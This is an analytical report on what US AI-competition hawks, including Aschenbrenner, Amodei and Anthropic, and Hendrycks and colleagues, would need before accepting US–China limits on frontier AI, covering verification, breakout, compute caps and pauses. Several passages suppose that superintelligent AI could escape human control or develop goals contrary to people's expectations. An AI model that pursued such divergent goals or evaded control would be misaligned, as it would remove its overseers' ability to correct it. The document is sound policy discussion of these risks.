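# Conditions under which US national-competition hawks say they would accept limits on AI

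## What the hawks are being asked to accept

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and several influential Americans hold that the United States must stay ahead. A "national-competition hawk" here means anyone who holds this view and judges any agreement on AI by its effect on the American lead, though not everyone who fits the description would accept the label. When others propose to slow or stop AI development, the hawks usually reply that China would carry on regardless. Some of them have also said what must be true before they would accept a limit. These acceptance conditions concern AI arms limits, which are agreements between states that cap, slow or pause the development or military use of advanced AI.

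When someone opposes a limit on AI because China would not stop, the practical questions are what China would have to do for them to accept it and how anyone would know that China had done it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that if companies in democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that by December he would support a pause in developing the most advanced models, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) described his position the same way. China would have to join the freeze, but how anyone would know it had done so depends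 on what "verifiable" means.

The conditions of four groups matter most. Amodei and Anthropic want a coalition of democracies to hold the lead, but have also said they expect they would join a verified pause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 after working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. China hawks in Congress work mainly through bills to keep advanced chips from China, including MATCH and OVERWATCH, which Amodei called a good first step in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026).

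### Compute, chips and a lead of months

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and more of it has reliably produced more capable systems. Amodei points to "scaling laws", which predict how general ability rises with computing power and have over a decade of evidence behind them. The chips that supply this power are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can count them and block their sale. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium, which let the states that secured it enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. The United States already uses export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, chiefly to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under license, according to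 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

How much of the American lead depends on chips is disputed. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, attributes it primarily to better access to compute and warns that China is determined to close that gap. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Aschenbrenner was less confident in the lead in 2024. In *Situational Awareness*' chapter *the free world must prevail*, he estimated that Chinese chips were only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's equivalents, an extra cost that a determined state could afford. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which spies can steal. If that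 last estimate is even roughly right, an agreement that counted only chips would not limit a large part of AI progress.

A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, measured in months of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. That rose to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that task length has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, a six-month lead means handling tasks nearly three times as long, which is a commercial advantage but not a decisive one.

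The hawks' argument depends on progress becoming much faster than this. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The most likely quick route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, though by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues, who call the process "intelligence recursion", ask readers to imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up development only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

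(The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more loosely. At a September 2026 summit the White House said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on it as the term for AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).)

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the US-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of only months could be as decisive if AI takeoff is fast enough. He extends this even to nuclear-armed opponents, since better sensors might find their submarines and swarms of tiny drones might disable their missiles.

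In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let a country carry out a disarming strike on a nuclear rival. He argues that no state could rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movement and other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. On Fearon's view, a country some months behind would still be safe from conquest, and an agreement that reduced the US lead would be less dangerous than hawks suppose. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, rightly or wrongly. The fear of falling behind would therefore affect any negotiation even if Fearon is right about the technology.

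### What the lead is for

The hawks also differ about why they want to be ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the United States has time to make AI safer. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that with a two-year lead, the country could delay for six months at a critical moment or shift much of its compute to research on keeping AI under control. With a two-month lead, it would have no margin and would almost certainly race. He also believes that the survival of the free world depends on winning the race.

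Others describe the US lead itself as the protection. Bessent called it the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and reject, a harder-line position. Its supporters oppose any government requirements on AI companies, even testing for weapons capabilities, because they fear these could let China win.

What a condition can achieve depends on why a hawk wants the US to lead. A hawk who wants a lead so that developers can be careful without falling behind has a reason to give it up for an agreement that secures the same care, but one who values being ahead for its own sake loses by any agreement that keeps the two countries level, even with perfect inspections.

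### Breakout, verification and detectability

Even a hawk who wants an agreement has to worry about breakout, in which a country leaves the agreement or secretly breaks it and races to a decisive advantage before others can respond. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to do this would make any early treaty unstable. The shorter the lead needed for a decisive advantage, the less time the honest party has to notice and catch up.

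Verification means establishing, to a standard each party accepts, that the others are keeping an agreement. Detectability is a lower standard, which requires only that a forbidden activity leave signs others could notice. Satellite pictures could reveal a huge new data center, for example, but not whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic regards even detectability as much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies, because developers can hide a training run far more easily than an army can hide a missile silo, and the equipment has many innocent uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" for a similar reason. AI's civilian and military forms are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to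 tell them apart.

### Four kinds of limit

"Limiting AI" can refer to several quite different agreements, and a person may accept one and refuse another.

The mildest limit is a ban on some military uses of AI. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, rather than AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Washington think tank CNAS recalled in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed more broadly that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent welcomed this pledge while insisting that American laboratories keep their lead. He saw no conflict between the two because the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and he is right that it leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes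 that neither government has yet explained how the pledge will work.

A cap goes further by setting a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, or on what the finished model may be able to do. Amodei has proposed a compute threshold for American law, above which models would have to pass outside testing for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block the release of these models, but the threshold is not a cap because companies could keep building larger ones. A cap falls hardest on whoever is ahead, since the follower can keep advancing until it reaches the ceiling. It would also become more restrictive every year if total AI computing capacity kept growing as it has. Goldstein puts that growth at more than 300 percent a year since 2022.

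A temporary pause in frontier work would in principle preserve the leader's position, although the follower could use the time to build chip factories. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt implausible because militaries want the hazardous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They argue that without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and keep working itself.

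The same three writers strongly favor rules to keep dangerous AI systems from terrorists and small pariah states. They want states to track chips, guard the files that contain trained models and make AI companies block malicious use. Such rules need not weaken either the United States or China relative to the other, which makes them easier for a hawk to accept. The two governments considered attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools as one subject for talks in the spring of 2026, according to The Daily Signal.

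Export controls do not belong on this list, since the United States imposes them on China without China's agreement. But they complicate it, because Beijing can see them as another move in the race even when a hawk regards them as preparation for restraint. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down and asking Washington to deny China powerful chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay.

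### Five questions for any condition

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A hawk's conditions for accepting limits need to specify much the same things, plus a date and a commitment from the person who sets them. The table compares two invented statements on five questions. The vague one is "We can talk about limits once China proves it is serious." In the precise one, a senator says that if China meets certain terms by the end of 2027, she will vote for a treaty that, for twelve months, bars both countries from any training run on more than 100,000 advanced chips.

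| Question | Vague condition | Precise condition |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen? | China must be "serious", which could mean a speech or the closure of its laboratories | China declares every data center holding more than 10,000 advanced chips |
| What evidence would show it? | None named | Two chip counts at every declared site, and no sign of an undeclared one |
| Who decides? | Presumably the speaker | A joint inspection team, in a published report |
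| By when? | No date | December 31, 2027 |
| What would the speaker then do? | "Talk" | Vote for the treaty |

A precise condition can still be unreasonable. If the senator had demanded inspectors inside every Chinese military base by next month, her terms would have been clear but had no chance of being met. Vagueness does not prove bad faith either, since a speaker may not know what inspectors will be able to measure in two years. But China could try to meet the senator's actual condition, and outsiders could tell whether it had succeeded. Neither is possible with the vague speaker's condition, and because that speaker has not promised to accept limits once it is met, they remain free to ask for something else.

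## Aschenbrenner: a deal once the race is decided

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should offer China an agreement once it is plainly going to win the AI race, but that one signed while the race is close would soon collapse. He made this case in June 2024 in a few paragraphs and a long footnote of *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter on why the free world must prevail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune (2025) that he could picture a general or national security official reading the essay and acting on it. A longtime specialist in AI governance told the magazine that the essay was a big achievement, though its ideas were not new.

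### Why he expects an early treaty to collapse

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers who never stop working, and he thinks this could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would run the factories, so the leading country would also outproduce everyone else, and its economy might grow by tens of percent a year. He therefore thinks a lead of a year or more, or perhaps of only months, would be decisive. If progress were very fast, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months. Even before they were widely used, the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking.

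If a lead of months can decide the outcome, a treaty that holds both countries back gives each a strong reason to cheat. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop short of superintelligence. If one secretly carries on, it gets there first and can dictate terms, and the other has lost for good. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the incentive to break out, and the fear that others will act on it, would make a treaty unstable. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" and points to the record of climate treaties, which he thinks deal with a much easier problem.

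However, the incentive and the fear need different remedies. If China's leaders prefer a mutual halt to a Chinese victory, perhaps because they think a rushed superintelligence could escape everyone's control, then only the fear of American cheating would make them race, and good inspections could remove that fear. If they would rather win even when the Americans keep their word, inspections help only by exposing a secret project early enough for the United States to respond.

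A government's temptation to cheat on a treaty depends partly on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose it values winning at 100 points, a treaty that holds at 50, and losing control of superintelligence at minus 1,000. Even if it were certain not to be caught, cheating would be the better choice only if the chance of losing control were below about 4.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but Aschenbrenner thinks it will be very hard to keep superhuman AI under control, and a government that agreed with him would see less to gain from a hasty secret project.

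Aschenbrenner argues that governments will come to fear the technology and want it at the same time. They will take the dangers seriously only once they believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. By then, he says, they will also have understood that being months behind could mean being behind forever. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel from the day the essay came out, he said the question was when Beijing and the American security establishment would see superintelligence as "absolutely decisive for national power".

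Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that the two realizations can happen at different times. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If officials think the same way, they may start to worry about safety before they conclude that months decide everything, and a treaty would have a better chance in that interval than Aschenbrenner allows. But this argument relies heavily on one article and one observer's impression. The article did not call for slowing down,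 and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### Stable and unstable arms control

In the footnote, Aschenbrenner explains why the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted. In the 1980s the two countries cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of warheads each. If each had kept 5,000 and one had secretly built 500 more, it would have gained almost no advantage, because the other could still have destroyed it in reply. A third country that built a few bombs could not have overpowered either of them.

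If the limit is zero, a country that hides 20 bombs is the only nuclear power. It has cheated far less than the country with 500 extra warheads, but it can threaten anyone without fear of nuclear retaliation. On this account, an agreement is stable when the honest party is still safe after the other has cheated.

Fast technical change can undermine even an agreement that permits large arsenals, because a new weapon may make the old ones useless. Aschenbrenner cites research on arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, to argue that disarmament during rapid change made the situation less stable.

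Aschenbrenner likens AI to a world with no bombs. The comparison depends on a condition he states in the footnote, that a lead of mere months would give an utterly decisive advantage. James Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power bear on that condition. If American and Chinese missiles would each survive a few months of the other country's lead, a country that cheated would gain money and better weapons but could not safely attack. An AI treaty would then be more like the agreements of the 1980s, and Aschenbrenner's main objection to signing one early would be much weaker.

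When a treaty stops development also matters. If both countries halt while superintelligence is still years of work away, a secret project would need years to get there, which gives the honest party far longer to notice it than if they had halted a few weeks from the finish. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to halt at the earlier point. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues assume no more trust between the two governments than Aschenbrenner does, so they make verification central to the draft. Aschenbrenner could reply that research is hard to police and that better algorithms would keep reducing the work needed to reach superintelligence while the treaty was in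 force.

Aschenbrenner's wording does not rule out such a plan. He writes that arms control looks extremely unstable if the race is tight, "at least in the early phase around superintelligence", and that the odds of a good enough treaty "seem slim".

### The offer

Aschenbrenner says the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on who may have the technology (nonproliferation) and norms for its safe use. He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win. The United States would make the offer to avoid a standoff or a desperate attack on Western AI projects.

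This is an unusual arms limit because Aschenbrenner mentions no cap on what the United States may build. The safety norms might bind it as well, though, and he writes elsewhere in the chapter that America should use its lead to enforce such norms on the rest of the world. His model is the nuclear bargain, backed by American military power, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a ban on the spread of weapons. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". However, China is one of the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, while under Aschenbrenner's deal it would be among those that go without.

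Aschenbrenner says the United States would need what he calls a healthy lead, "say 2 years", before any deal. That lead would serve much of the purpose that other people want a treaty to serve, because the country could use part of it to work on safety. If China continued at full speed, a six-month American pause would shrink a 24-month lead to 18 months, but it would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. Such a pause, which Aschenbrenner calls cashing in part of the lead, does not require China's consent or any inspections.

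However, *Situational Awareness* also describes a lead of about two years as enough for "complete dominance", including the ability to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. A lead that gave Washington time to be careful would also let it disarm China, and Chinese leaders could not easily tell which it intended.

### What a losing country might do

Aschenbrenner concedes that this is dangerous. He expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", at least initially. In another footnote, he writes that there will be a limited window before the leader's advantage becomes permanent, and a big incentive during it to disable the enemy's computing clusters. Hendrycks and his co-authors build a strategy on that threat, while Aschenbrenner treats it as a hazard on the way to victory.

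Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win, but by then China would also see that its time to act is running out. Instead of attacking American data centers, China could invade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Aschenbrenner notes that many observers think China could be ready to invade by around 2027, which is also when he expects AGI. He compares the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan to most of the world's uranium having been in Berlin in 1960.

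The best reply is that the offer is meant to give China a better option than attacking. An attack on the United States or Taiwan could start a nuclear war, might fail, and would destroy the trade that China depends on. A deal that left the Communist Party in power and made the country much richer would be more attractive. For this to work, Washington has to make the offer while China can still do serious damage, because afterwards the United States has little reason to concede anything. The offer also has to be generous when many Americans will feel that they have won and owe China nothing.

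China might also refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to encourage a mutual deal by threatening China with "throttling", whereas Aschenbrenner relies on the prospect of defeat. Both could be right about Chinese behavior, since a country may refuse second place until it loses hope of coming first. But then a deal along Aschenbrenner's lines could not come until very late in the race, when the temptation to attack is strongest.

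### Why China might not believe the promise

Even if China wants the deal, it has to believe that a country with complete military dominance will keep a promise of noninterference. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a promise has little credibility if the party making it will later be strong enough to break it without consequences. The Soviet Union could respond to American cheating by building more missiles, but by Aschenbrenner's own account, China would have no comparable response to superintelligence.

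The promise is also hard to reconcile with much of what he says. In the chapter, he says the Chinese government put a million Uyghurs in concentration camps and crushed a free Hong Kong. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* highlights the opening of the Patel interview, where Aschenbrenner lists "whether the CCP survives" among the things at stake. An official in Beijing who read this would reasonably wonder how long noninterference would last. Enforcing nonproliferation is itself interference, since someone would have to inspect Chinese laboratories and data centers and respond to any violation.

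Washington could make the promise more believable by handing over some of the benefits early, such as medicines or energy technology that it could not take back. It could give allied governments a formal say in how it used superintelligence, which would suit Aschenbrenner's talk of an alliance of democracies. It could also leave China's nuclear forces alone and not build defenses that would make them useless, though this would give up part of the advantage that the race was meant to secure. Aschenbrenner discusses none of these measures. He would probably reply that China need not fully trust the promise, only prefer it to certain defeat. That may be enough to get China to sign, but a government that signed for this reason would have every motive to keep a secret AI project going as insurance.

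### When a victory would be "clear"

The offer depends on the word "clear", and Aschenbrenner gives no measure for it. He gives two years as an example of a healthy lead but never says that a lead of that size would settle the race. He also does not say who would make the judgment. American officials would have to be convinced before they made the offer, and Chinese leaders before they accepted it. The two groups would have different evidence, much of it secret, and each would have reasons to exaggerate its strength.

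Elsewhere in the chapter, Aschenbrenner warns Americans against counting China out. He points out that OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later. This example is an equally good reason to distrust an American president's judgment that China has lost.

Theft makes it even harder to judge whether the race is decided. Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that unless American laboratories became far more secure, they would leak their key AGI breakthroughs, or even the finished models, within 12 to 24 months. A country that stole a model able to do AI research could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first if it took fewer precautions than the United States. The United States could therefore believe it had a two-year lead when it had none. A clear victory would seem to require confidence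 that nobody has copied the leading models, but intelligence agencies can rarely rule out an undetected theft.

In his defense, nobody could have written a good test of victory in 2024, when it was unclear which abilities would matter most. Governments often act on an overall estimate of a rival's strength without setting a threshold in advance. A published threshold would also show China what to hide. These are reasons not to demand an exact number, but they don't explain why he doesn't say who would make the estimate or what should happen if Washington and Beijing disagree about it.

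### What he has said since 2024

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have repeated, revised or withdrawn the offer in public in 2025 or 2026. He now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, and in November 2026 he sent its investors a letter of more than 160 pages. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports the letter's forecasts and the fund's results but mentions no proposal about China. *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (虎嗅网, 2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists fifty of his boldest claims, many from the letter. For the claims that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that the free world must win, it cites the 2024 essay instead. These reports give little evidence that he has added anything on the subject or changed his mind.

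The letter does bear on how soon his condition would have to be met. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), he expects Claude to do half of Anthropic's research and development without human help by June 2027 and 95 percent by that November, with full superintelligence following in 2028. He admits that the curve behind the automation dates is a hypothesis, not a fit to data. If the dates are roughly right, the United States has a year or two to establish a clear lead, make the offer and persuade China to accept it. 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic is the fund's largest private holding, so an agreement that froze frontier development before then could cost him and his investors a great deal.

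Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026, before either had won the race, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout, which concerns agreements that restrain a country. A dialogue leaves both countries free to race, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.

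### The five questions

Aschenbrenner is more specific about the terms of the deal than about when the United States should offer it. China could not meet his condition through good conduct, as it could the senator's invented one. Even if China declared every data center and admitted every inspector, he would still advise against a treaty while the race was close. Under his condition, the United States would never offer the deal if neither country pulled clearly ahead.

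| Question | Aschenbrenner's answer |
|---|---|
| What must happen? | The United States gets far enough ahead that it is going to win decisively |
| What evidence would show it? | None named; he gives two years as an example of a healthy lead, not as proof of victory |
| Who decides? | Not stated; presumably the US government, though China's leaders would have to reach the same conclusion |
| By when? | No date; his 2026 forecast implies 2028 at the latest |
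| What would the speaker then do? | He would have the United States offer noninterference and shared benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety norms, but as a private investor he cannot commit it to do so |

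## Amodei and Anthropic: from a coalition of democracies to a conditional pause

In October 2024 Dario Amodei held a view close to Aschenbrenner's, that democracies should get well ahead in AI and then offer their rivals terms. By December 2026 he was also saying that Anthropic should join a worldwide pause while the race was still undecided, provided that China took part and others could verify that it had. He kept the first idea alongside the second. In June 2026, six days after Anthropic said it would expect to join a verified pause, he published a plan for a coalition of democracies that included no negotiated limit with China.

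### The entente strategy

Amodei proposes the coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits for medicine, poor countries and the economy. He gives the idea a few paragraphs and calls it his "current guess". He expects AI to improve health more or less wherever people use it, but sees no strong reason to think it favors democracy or peace, because governments can also use it for propaganda and surveillance. So he wants democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Otherwise, authoritarian states might overpower them or use the technology to tighten control at home.

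Amodei calls his plan the entente strategy, after the title of a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting advantage, which he says could be temporary, to gain military superiority (the stick). It would also offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same bargain looked better than holding out.

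An adversary that accepted the coalition's offer would have to "give up competing with democracies". In exchange, it would receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. This arms limit is one-sided because the adversary stops while the coalition carries on. Aschenbrenner's deal is similarly one-sided, but Amodei's coalition would start recruiting early and wait for the holdouts to agree.

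Beijing would find Amodei's version harder to accept in one respect. Aschenbrenner would promise China noninterference, whereas Amodei hopes that democracies will use their better AI to "win the information war" and open channels that autocracies cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up. Along with the new medicines, China's leaders would be importing a tool for removing them from power. Amodei could answer that holding out against a richer and better-armed coalition would be worse for them. He concedes that the plan would be very difficult and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance incentives and threats.

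### January 2026: a buffer instead of an agreement

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei explained why he did not expect an agreement. He shared the stage with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on a panel that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to January 20. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within perhaps one or two years, and said he wished Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years were right. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down.

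According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow. He proposed not selling chips to China. He said the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work something out.

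Amodei gave the full argument six days later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He says the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. He sees no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" that could make authoritarian countries stop, and he does not mention any attempt to ask them.

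Amodei thought "a slight moderation" in the pace was possible. If democracies denied autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, they would gain a buffer of a few years, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, much as Aschenbrenner would use part of a lead. Laws and industry standards would restrain companies inside the democracies. Amodei does not say how much of the buffer he would use, only that democracies should still "comfortably beat the autocracies".

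Amodei says in a footnote that the buffer could last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. His plan therefore works best if powerful AI arrives soon, as he expects. He thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period will very likely fall within those years. If it came a decade later, the democracies might have no buffer left.

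The plan needs nothing from Beijing, so it sets no condition for accepting limits on AI. It does show that Amodei wants the lead partly to gain time, which an agreement could provide just as well. But he also wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses", and he says the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to an AI-enabled totalitarian state. A pause would do little about that, since the Party could keep using its existing AI to watch its citizens.

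The January essay does contain one international proposal. Amodei wants a taboo on the worst uses of powerful AI, and would treat some mass surveillance, mass propaganda and offensive use of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. This would restrict what governments do with AI without limiting how capable it becomes. He also thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be justified, if stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger appeared.

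### June 2026: what a pause would require

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's Anthropic Institute, came out on June 4, according to Scientific American. Favaro and Clark warn that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready, and say that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. That option would require ways for developers to check that others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. If those existed, Anthropic expects it would join a verified pause.

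This is a forecast of the company's own behavior, which is weaker than a promise. It also depends on someone building a way to check compliance and on the other relevant developers then stopping. Anthropic defines those developers as well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, so neither a pact among American companies nor a treaty that one leading laboratory could ignore would be enough.

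The laboratories would have to stop "under the same conditions", but Anthropic does not say whether that means on the same day or at the same level of ability. Suppose China's best model is six months behind America's. If everyone stops on the same day, the gap stays at six months. If everyone stops at the same level of ability, the American laboratories halt first and the Chinese ones keep working until they catch up. Both rules treat the parties identically on paper, but an American hawk could accept the first and would probably reject the second, while China would prefer the second.

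Each laboratory would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thinks the temptation to break the pause would be enormous. It notes that countries have verified limits on other complex technologies, citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the infrastructure and trust behind such arrangements took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think the world has that long.

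Anthropic leaves open the important questions of how a pause would be triggered, lifted and adjudicated. If a pause ended on a fixed date, it could expire before researchers had learned to control the systems in question. If it ended only when they had proved a system safe, it might never end, and a government that feared this would be reluctant to sign. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other as adjudicator, and no existing body has the access or the expertise. Goldstein describes the whole proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

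A single company could pause immediately without any of this. Anthropic says such a pause would accomplish much less, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

Amodei took up the idea himself in an ABC News interview on June 10. "My point is that we should be willing to at least try," he told Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*. He said all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to agree, and others would have to be able to verify their compliance. He added, "I don't trust China at all." He thought that if China had built Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at finding software security flaws, China would have attacked the United States with it and helped Russia in Ukraine.

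It is consistent to distrust a government and still want a verified agreement with it, since governments that trust each other would have little need for verification. But distrust affects how much evidence of a violation it takes to give up on an agreement. Suppose inspectors found that a Chinese data center was using more electricity than its declared work could explain. Someone who thought China generally kept its word might accept an innocent explanation, while someone who did not trust it at all might consider the agreement over. Amodei did not say how he would treat such a case.

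On the day of the interview he also published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which describes the coalition in more detail. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Coalition members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and coordinate their rules on dangerous models. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. If some regimes stayed out, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

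The essay proposes no negotiated limit with China. Amodei says that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and require more aggressive regulation, but he doesn't say whether that would include a treaty. In a footnote he cites *When AI builds itself* for its data on self-improvement but doesn't mention its proposal for a pause.

Joining the coalition would also require far more of China than joining a pause. Members have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. For the Chinese government, this would mean dismantling much of its domestic surveillance, although Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. A pause would require China's laboratories to stop work at the frontier and let others verify that they had stopped. That is a large demand, but the Communist Party could meet it and stay in power.

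### From a slowdown to a global pause

By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown in his own name, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He did not want progress to stop, and thought it would still seem fast even after a slowdown. The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed the essay.

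Amodei published a second essay on November 30 and pitched it as "Part Two" of the first (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also delayed a training run by at least six weeks.

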